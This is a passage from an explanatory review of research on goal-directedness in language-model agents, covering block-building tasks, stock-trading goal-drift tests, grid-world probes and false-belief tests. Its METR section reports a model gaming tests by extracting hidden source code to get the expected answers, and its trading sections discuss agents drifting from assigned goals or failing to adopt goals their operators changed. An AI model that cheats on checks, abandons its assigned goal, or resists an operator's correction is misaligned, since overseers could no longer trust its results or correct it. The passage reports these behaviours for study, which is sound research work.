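A model could also do badly because it does not see how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the runs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach. However, models needed a hint in the three tasks with two towers, because they did not reliably realise that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers therefore told them in the instructions that the problem effectively required checking every possible division.

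Models might also do worse because the conversation gets longer, or because they drift from the goal as it does. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block before asking for the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not. Length is therefore not the full explanation. But the researchers had also decided for the models what to measure and in what order, so the improvement could come from better planning as well as from more effort.

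When a model states an intention and does not act on it, the cause may be a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) scored how strongly a reasoning model's written reasoning expressed an intention to explore. The scores had no detectable correlation with two of three measures of exploration in the model's choices. When the researchers gave the model a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. This suggests that the model had limited ability to work out where it was uncertain. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more readings and did not, it may similarly have failed to judge how much they would help.

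*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) points out that how much information a model should gather depends on the resources needed to get it and how likely the model is to succeed without it. Models failed to choose the best amount even in simple settings. The instructions in the block tests did not penalize extra readings, but developers may have trained the models to keep their work short.

No published study appears to have repeated the block tests on newer models. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, which are models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, but with a different task and method.

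### Encouragement and incentives

If models hold back, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues added "Really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the Information Gathering task, and in other runs told it that its answer did not matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than predicted from its measured ability. This gap is hard to reconcile with its nearly full score on the same task, unless most of the gap was in the five-block version.

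This was one model on one task, but Nahum and colleagues found a similar imbalance across a wider range of tasks. Telling models that a task was meaningless or that effort was futile reliably reduced their effort and performance. Promises of money and other motivating messages had mixed effects.

Newer models can respond strongly to direct requests for effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models on four writing tasks, including essays and translations. In 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, a panel of other models preferred the work that followed an appeal for effort. Leaving out ties, that work won 76.8% of comparisons on average. These comparisons show that the work improved but don't measure how close it came to the model's best, so they are consistent with the block-building result.

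Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they seem to prefer. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and used its choices to rank them. The rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Zhou and Ackerman then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons against work done for a low-ranked one, indistinguishable from chance. A consistent preference is therefore not enough to show that a model will use its abilities to get what it prefers.

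### Which goal the model pursues

The block scores measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the model other goals, such as finishing quickly. A model that balances accuracy against speed would score poorly even if it pursued that combination perfectly. The same applies to a model that objects to the purpose of its work. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful outcome to success, the resulting writing won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing that had no outcome attached. An evaluator who scored only the writing would see a lack of effort, but the model's training against harmful requests could explain the result.

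Sometimes researchers cannot even tell whether a model has achieved the goal. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long people would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time, not how long the model itself can run.

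GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but also removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

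METR was measuring capability, but the same ambiguity would affect a goal-directedness score, because researchers must decide what counts as a return to use the formula. Suppose an agent could solve eight out of ten tasks legitimately, but it solves only four that way and cheats on another four. A random policy solves none. The agent scores 4/8, or 0.5, if the goal is to solve the tasks as intended, but the same behaviour scores 8/8, or 1, if the goal is to pass by any means.

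METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Researchers could state the rules more explicitly and test the model again. If the cheating stopped, the model had probably taken the original instructions to allow it. If it continued, the goal of passing the test would explain the model's behaviour better than the goal it was given.

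## Keeping to a goal under pressure: the stock-trading tests

In the falling-tower task, an agent suffers a setback but has no rival goal. Agents in real use often read emails, documents and requests that promote goals other than the one they were assigned. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal under this kind of pressure. They call a gradual departure from the goal "goal drift" and judge it from behaviour alone, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

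### The trading task

The agent manages investments for a fictional company, Apex Capital. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) sets its goal, which is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents one quarter. The agent receives money to invest, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's emissions. In a typical quarter, high-emission stocks grow by 8% or more and low-emission stocks by less than 2%, so the agent cannot achieve both goals.

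The pressure comes from news about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy clients and staff, and unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also sees articles that praise its new direction. No message tells it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing pension funds that needed better returns.

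In a harder version, the agent must, under its system prompt, maximise profits until the company manages $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. It has to check for itself whether the company has reached the target. The profit-maximising phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. The 64-step phases averaged about 91,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and some whole runs exceeded 140,000.

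### Drift through action and through inaction

Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run, in which the agent pursued its original goal from the start without pressure. One score covers what the agent buys, and the other covers what it fails to sell:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_t\alpha(t)}{\sum_t\theta(t)},\qquad \mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

$$\psi=\frac{\beta(t_N)}{\Omega(t_N)},\qquad \mathrm{GD}_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

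- The subscript b marks the baseline run, and e marks the run under evaluation.
- α is the money invested in stocks that suit the original goal, and θ is all the money available to invest. For the evaluated run, the sums leave out the temporary phase.
- β is the value of the agent's holdings in stocks that suit the temporary goal, and Ω is the value of its whole portfolio, both at the final step.

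Suppose the original goal is to minimise emissions. The agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the baseline run, but only 60% after a period of maximising profits. Its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If high-emission stocks make up $150 million of its final $500 million portfolio, compared with $25 million of $500 million in the baseline, its drift through inaction is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

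Because negative differences count as zero, random variation can look like drift. If an agent invests 10 percentage points more than the baseline in one run and 10 points less in another, the average score is 0.05 even though the average difference is zero.

### Results on four models from 2024

All four models drifted over 30 steps of pressure when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other completely.

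The high scores may partly reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since someone told to maximise profits might still listen to clients who care about emissions. Arike and colleagues also used the stricter prompt in every baseline run, so the scores for the simple prompt reflect the difference in wording as well as the pressure.

All the tests with a temporary goal used the strict wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs and very little through inaction, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without added pressure. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely according to the original goal, but the longer the first phase lasted, the more of its old holdings it kept.

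When Arike and colleagues asked the models to state their goals at the end, the answers broadly matched the scores. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had drifted from its original goal but could still state it. It correctly described both phases of its instructions, then said it was now selecting investments purely for growth and returns.

### Why a long history can change behaviour

Agents do not seem to drift only because their instructions are far back in the conversation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, most drift scores were much lower than after a real first phase.

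Another possibility is that the agent copies the pattern of its earlier replies. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The models drifted more as the number of meaningless replies increased. Scores also tended to be higher at the phase lengths where they were higher in the original test, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.89 for the three models that drifted. But each correlation is based on only five phase lengths, most were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

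The random strings also show a weakness of the drift score, because an agent that copied them could not use its trading tools and would receive the maximum score without having adopted the rival goal. Swapping histories between models comes closer to testing the original question. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet started buying the wrong stocks when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not statistically significant.

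*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports the idea that models copy their own history. On a different task, a model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its own mistakes.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on five models released in 2025, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode. They used a score that depends on the portfolio at a given step, so an agent can return to zero after correcting its mistakes:

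$$\mathrm{GD}_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{aligned}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

B is the amount of money in stocks that suit the system prompt's goal, in stocks that conflict with it, and in total. If an agent has $60 million in suitable stocks, $20 million in unsuitable ones and $20 million in cash, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (60 − 20)/100, or 0.3. These scores are not comparable with Arike and colleagues' because there is no baseline to subtract and an agent that holds only cash scores 0.5.

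In the main test, the goal was to maximise profits and the pressure was to lower emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered within the 10 remaining steps.

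The table compares this with three other tests. In the second takeover, GPT-4o mini completed 32 steps with a temporary goal of low emissions and then 10 more. In the reversal test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. In the last test, a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | Recovered consistently after pressure on GPT-4o mini | Recovered consistently after GPT-4o mini's temporary goal | Adopted the reversed goal | Kept to the system prompt over the user |
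|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes | In every run |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | Third most often |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | Yes | More often than the standard version |

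Some of the inherited drift came from old holdings. After the temporary goal ended, most models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Qwen3-235B kept such stocks even when it had carried out the first phase itself. It called them prime candidates for sale but held them because it had received no explicit order to sell. Adding a prompt line that told agents to reinvest existing holdings as well helped GPT-5-mini considerably in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues used a single GPT-4o mini run as the history that models inherited, so a different run might have produced different results.

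### Following the instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, and the system prompt usually outranks the user. Menon and colleagues conclude that following this hierarchy is a poor predictor of resistance to drift. The two GPT models kept to the system prompt in the last test and also resisted drift. But Qwen3-235B came third in that test and was among the models most prone to inherited drift, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user but resisted indirect pressure. However, a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate relationship.

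The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, and pressured them to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the proportion of possible ordering mistakes that appeared in the queue. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. But critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so a low score meant the agent had carried out a policy that many people would want it to question.

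Training can make some goals easier to abandon than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests and a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request, but it rarely broke a rule that favoured security. GPT-5 mini was also one of the two models most resistant to drift in the trading task, so its low drift there was not a general tendency to keep to any goal it was given.

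### Rubric scores of persistence

A rubric measures persistence by assigning a level to an agent's behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose one called FIT-Eval to help decide how much human oversight a system needs. It has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4: purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment and coherence. Two of them concern persistence:

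| Score | Purpose | Temporal commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reacts without representing a goal | Abandons tasks immediately |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easily redirected | Persists for two or three steps |
| 2 | Keeps a goal within one context or over a short period | Reliably maintains tasks of medium length |
| 3 | Keeps a goal despite distractions or moderate disruption | Maintains long-term plans under mild disruption |
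| 4 | Forms robust, persistent policies that carry over between contexts | Withstands adversarial or very noisy disruption |

The final score is the average of the five dimension scores. A score below 1 puts the system at intentionality level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. A system that scores 3 on every dimension is at level 3, and so is one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 2 for coherence and 1 for foresight. Both average 3.0, although the second pursues its goals very persistently with little idea of the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend also reporting the separate scores, which would show this difference.

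The dimensions come from legal and philosophical accounts of intention, which gives them some content validity. But the thresholds do not rest on any measurements, and there is no evidence yet that a system at 3.0 needs different safeguards from one at 2.9. Chiappetta and Mahari's only example is a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant, which they score at about 3.0. They describe the thresholds as provisional and the framework as "not a validated benchmark", and they leave tests of agreement between raters for future work.

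A drift score is easier to check because it comes from recorded trades, but it covers a much narrower range of behaviour. The takeover results also show that placing a model on the rubric would be hard. Qwen3-235B withstood adversarial messages for 30 steps, which suggests a high score for temporal commitment, but it adopted the drift in another agent's history.

Persistence can also be measured by counting completed work. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents kept working until an external check confirmed that they had produced the requested number of distinct, valid items. In some settings, agents with standard control software completed no tasks, while software that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. Persistence can therefore depend on the control software as well as the model.

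### Obedience, habit or a maintained goal

An agent with a low drift score may be obeying its prompt, repeating what it did before, or maintaining a goal that guides its choices. These explanations predict the same trades while the instructions and stocks stay the same. A test that psychologists use for habits can help separate them. In animal experiments, researchers pair food with an unpleasant injection, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), moderately trained rats then press a lever for the food less often, while extensively trained rats may keep pressing.

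A trading experiment could use two similar changes. In one, the instructions stay the same but the emissions of the two groups of stocks are reversed, so that the agent has to buy different stocks to achieve the same goal. In the other, the stocks stay the same, but the operator openly withdraws the goal and asks for something else. The explanations then predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | Stocks change, instructions stay the same | Operator withdraws the goal |
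|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps buying the same stocks | Keeps buying the same stocks |
| Obedience | Buys the stocks that now suit the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Goal maintained independently of instructions | Buys the stocks that now suit the goal | Keeps pursuing the old goal |

Researchers would need to repeat both tests after short and long histories, because a habit should strengthen with repetition. They would also need to check that the agent can make the right trades in a fresh conversation, to rule out a lack of ability.

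Menon and colleagues' reversal test is close to the second change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit after the system prompt told them to minimise emissions. The cause could be habit or attachment to the old goal, but the models may also have missed the change, because Menon and colleagues edited the original prompt without announcing it. Neither trading study reversed the stocks while keeping the instructions the same, so we cannot tell from the results which explanation is right.

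The second change also shows why more persistence is not always better. An agent should drop a goal when an operator with the authority to withdraw it does so. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. FIT-Eval's purpose scale gives lower scores to systems that adopt the most recent goal they see. Unless evaluators record who issued the new goal, an agent that correctly accepts a change of instructions could get the same low score as one that adopts a new goal from any email.

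## Checking behaviour against internal representations: the grid-world study

The trading studies did not show what guided the agents' choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then trained probes to read information about the grid and the model's upcoming moves from its internal activations.

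### The navigation task

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It received the grid as text, with one symbol per square marking a wall, an open square, its position (A) or the goal (G). Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each step it reasoned in writing, then moved up, down, left or right.

The whole grid is always visible, so the model doesn't need to explore or remember what it has seen. This makes it easier to judge how well it pursues the goal. Arghal and colleagues first tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same.

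The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with six wall densities from open rooms to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. A search algorithm found the optimal moves from every square, meaning those that begin a shortest path to the goal. Per-action accuracy is the proportion of a run's moves that are optimal:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\left(a_t\in\pi^*(s_t)\right)$$

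- τ is the run, and T is the number of moves in it.
- a is the move the agent makes at step t, and s is the square it is on.
- π* gives the set of optimal moves from that square.
- The symbol 𝟙 counts 1 for an optimal move and 0 for any other.

Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the agent and two squares down, with no walls between them. Moving right and moving down are both optimal at first. If the agent moves right, right, up, down, right, down and down, only the third move is wrong, so its accuracy is 6/7, or 86%. An agent that kept stepping away from the goal and back would score 50% without reaching it, so the success rate matters too.

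Average accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. We would expect these declines from an agent that pursues the goal with limited ability.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, but they would expose an agent that relied on a habit such as going right first. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither accuracy nor success changed significantly, and the estimated effects were small.

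### A key that opens nothing

In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to collect a key to open it. The agent succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. These results fit both the goal in the instructions and a tendency to collect any key and then go to G, because both predict the same moves when a door is in the way.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but collected the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Non-optimal moves were rare, since accuracy was still 97.2%, and some random mistakes would also have led towards the key.

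Finally, the researchers gave the agent two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, although nothing in its assigned goal favoured that path. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs in each condition, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

An evaluator who measured only success would have seen the agent reach the goal almost every time, with or without the door, and missed the key's influence. As with the mouse and the cheese, success cannot distinguish two similar goals unless they lead to different moves, as these do once the door is gone.

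It is also unclear why the key attracted the agent. The model may have learned from games that keys are worth collecting, or it may have applied the prompt's instructions about keys where they were irrelevant. The prompt for these tests explains that keys unlock doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. Repeating the test without this explanation would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

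### Decoding the grid

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. They did this at three formatting tokens just before the model began its written reasoning, and again just after it finished. They then trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of one square to classify that square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They applied the probe to every square to produce a decoded map of the grid, which they call a cognitive map.

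On their conference poster, Arghal and colleagues report that a two-layer probe labelled 69% to 75% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, labelled 20% to 39% correctly. They conclude that the model encodes the grid in a non-linear form.

The decoded maps were blurred. On the largest grids, the probe labelled the true goal square correctly 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, so it marked about twelve goal squares per grid. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most probable square, it was the true goal in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest. For the agent's position, the figures were 83% and 40%. Random guessing on a 15×15 grid would be right less than 1% of the time, so the activations seem to carry information about both positions.

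Overall accuracy is harder to interpret because a probe can learn part of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. The sample grids in the prompts have walls all around the edge. If the other grids do too, a probe that receives coordinates can learn to label edge squares as walls using little information from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends also training probes on tasks with arbitrary labels, which only the probe could learn. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on this control.

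Arghal and colleagues compared probe types, layers, and probes trained for a single grid size, but they report no control task. A similar check would be to train the same probe on activations from the wrong grids. Any remaining accuracy would come from the coordinates and regularities in the grids.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the model represents where the letter G is. The model could represent a wall's position equally well without aiming for the wall. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object that researchers who look for goals inside a model still have to decide what counts as a goal.

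### Decoding the planned moves

Arghal and colleagues trained a separate decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once, since a decoder that worked move by move could have predicted a move to the right just because its last two predictions were also to the right.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
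|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| Next four moves all correct | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Next five moves all correct | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Squares labelled correctly on the decoded map | 75% | 60% | Not reported |

After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to decode, while its later moves and the map were harder. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the whole grid to choosing the next move.

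Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer sequences. If each move were guessed independently with 40% accuracy, all four would be right about 2.6% of the time. The decoder got all four right 13% of the time. This could reflect a plan, but paths also tend to continue in a straight line, and a decoder can learn that from the training runs. A better baseline would be a decoder that had learned the usual shapes of paths without seeing any activations.

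The decoder also missed information that the model had. Arghal and colleagues note that reasoning models have usually chosen a move by the end of their reasoning, but the decoder identified that move only 54% of the time. The choice is probably available in the written reasoning, which the model can still use. So a drop in decoding accuracy at three tokens does not mean the model has lost the information.

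### When a wrong move fits the decoded map

An agent with a mistaken picture of the grid could make a wrong move while pursuing the right goal. Suppose the goal is three squares directly to the right, so moving right is the only optimal move, but the agent moves down. If the decoded map puts the goal one square lower than it really is, moving down is also optimal on that map.

Arghal and colleagues found that, depending on grid size, between 42% and 74% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were optimal on the map decoded from the model's internal representations. The figure was 88% at a low wall density but only 37% in mazes. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, could explain a substantial share of the mistakes.

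Some of these matches must be accidental, because in open space two of the four moves are often optimal wherever the goal is. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map did, at every grid size. Combining the reported rates gives these approximate figures:

| Grid | Moves optimal only on the decoded map | Moves optimal only on the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 1.3 in 100 | 8.6 in 100 |
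| 15×15 | 12.8 in 100 | 13.1 in 100 |

If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, the map should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did. Instead, on the small grids, the agent often moved correctly where the map was wrong. The model probably has more accurate information than the probe recovered, since it can reread the grid while it reasons.

On the poster, Arghal and colleagues also considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, and found that the maps then accounted for more of the agent's moves. But adding positions makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would improve even if the extra positions were arbitrary.

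### Decodable information and used information

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may read information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. As in the Othello experiment, a complex probe may also compute features itself, a concern reported in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The grid study's main results come from a non-linear probe because the linear one did poorly.

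To test whether the model used the decoded information, Arghal and colleagues changed its activations, as researchers do with the Othello model. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They chose pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal moves in common. The agent chose correctly on both grids in each pair. If the copied activations determined the agent's choice, its move should change.

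Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map. Copying all layers at once always changed it. In a control where the move should not have changed, it stayed the same in all 144 attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers, and they regard the causal link between the decoded maps and behaviour as unproven. The all-layer result does not establish that link. When the copied tokens are the grid itself, replacing every layer is much like showing the model the other grid, so a changed move shows little more than that the model uses the grid it is given.

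In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a more direct sign of the gap. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two other models on 5×5 grids where the agent could see only the neighbouring squares and those it had already discovered. A linear probe ranked the four possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to the goal on the map known so far. In 37.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in only 0.1%.

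This suggests a different explanation for the agent's mistakes. A false picture of the grid could make a wrong move reasonable, but here the information needed for a better move was present and the agent did not act on it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness, this might count as unused ability. However, the probe may have combined pieces of information that the model never put together, although a linear probe is less able to do this than a more complex one. The task also included hidden squares, which Arghal and colleagues had avoided, so each explanation may be right for its own setting.

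Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a different direction from how activations change when the values of the moves change. Steering GPT-OSS-20B along this direction raised its success from 58 to 64 of 100 grids. A direction that is good for reading information can therefore be poor for controlling behaviour. The gap between what a probe can read and what a model does also appears outside navigation. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong one from about 50 candidates.

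Coding tasks have provided stronger evidence that a model uses an encoded goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of steps, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They recorded the output of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, just before the model wrote the code for a step. When they inserted this output into the model as it processed a program in another language, the model began to carry out the same step there. The average success rate was about 87%, as judged by another model that gave credit for partial implementations.

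The encoding could therefore direct behaviour in a new setting, which a probe alone cannot show. But blocking the same 122 heads from reading the task left the model's ability largely intact, so other parts of the model could serve the same function. The steps were also in the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found that models of this size did not reliably keep following the steps when they met obstacles.

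A comparable test for the grid would transfer only the encoding of the goal's position and check whether the agent then headed for the new position. Researchers would also need to try it on other models and tasks, since Arghal and colleagues studied one model in one kind of environment. They used a low reasoning setting because the model otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids. Their method also requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for most of the strongest systems.

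## False-belief stories and their altered versions

Most tests of theory of mind use questions about what a character in a story believes. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be mistaken. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the child watches someone move an object while the character who first placed it is away, then indicates where that character will look for it. Children usually develop this understanding between the ages of four and six.

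A child's answer is informative only if the character is wrong about where the object is. If nobody moved the object, the child could answer correctly just by saying where it is.

### Two classic stories

The best-known false-belief story, from 1985, is about Sally, whose marble is moved by Anne. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the examiner asks a child where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is, and where it was at the beginning. The last two questions check that the child has followed the story and remembers it. In a harder version, the examiner asks where Anne thinks Sally will look, which tests second-order belief, or a belief about somebody else's belief.

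Psychologists call this plot an unexpected transfer. In a version for language models, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John then comes home, not knowing what has happened. Like Sally, he should look for the cat in the basket, where he left it.

In an unexpected-contents story, the character's evidence is misleading rather than out of date. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label, but she has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She should therefore believe that it contains chocolate, although the reader knows that it contains popcorn.

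In 2000, the psychologists Paul Bloom and Tim German gave two reasons to stop using false-belief tasks as a test of theory of mind. First, a child who can attribute beliefs may still fail, because the task also requires following the plot, remembering it and understanding the question. Second, theory of mind includes other abilities, so someone may understand what other people want or intend without yet being able to reason about false beliefs.

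Both objections are reasons not to conclude too much from a failure. With language models, researchers also worry about concluding too much from a success, because a model might pass without attributing beliefs to anyone.

### From 93% to 75%

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a preprint with results for 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, like six-year-olds. The GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 solved 93%, like nine-year-olds, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*.

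Shapira and colleagues point out that the character was wrong in every one of these stories. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that a model can therefore pass by assuming that the character will make a mistake. A model that always named the place where the object was not would score 100%.

Kosinski closed this gap in the published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story and three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true. For example, Sam's belief would be true if the bag were labeled correctly. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, which in Sam's case would have the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model that always answers as if the character is mistaken fails the true-belief stories, and one that favors the answer "chocolate" regardless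 of the story fails the reversed ones.

A model had to solve all eight versions to get credit for a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, while davinci-003 solved only 20%. To see how demanding this rule is, suppose that a model gets each version right with probability p and that its errors are independent. It then solves a whole task with probability p⁸, so a result of 75% gives

$$p=0.75^{1/8}\approx 0.965$$

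GPT-4 would therefore have been right on about 96.5% of the versions. The same calculation gives about 82% for davinci-003. A model that guessed between two answers would solve (1/2)⁸ of the tasks, or about 0.4%.

Errors may not be independent, because some plots are probably harder than others. GPT-4's accuracy across all versions could be anywhere from 75%, if it got every version of the failed tasks wrong, to 96.9%, if it got only one version of each wrong. Solving a task also took sixteen correct answers rather than eight, because Kosinski used two prompts for each version, or 640 in total. If the answers were independent, a model would need 98.2% accuracy on each to solve 75% of the tasks, and guessing would solve a task about 0.0015% of the time.

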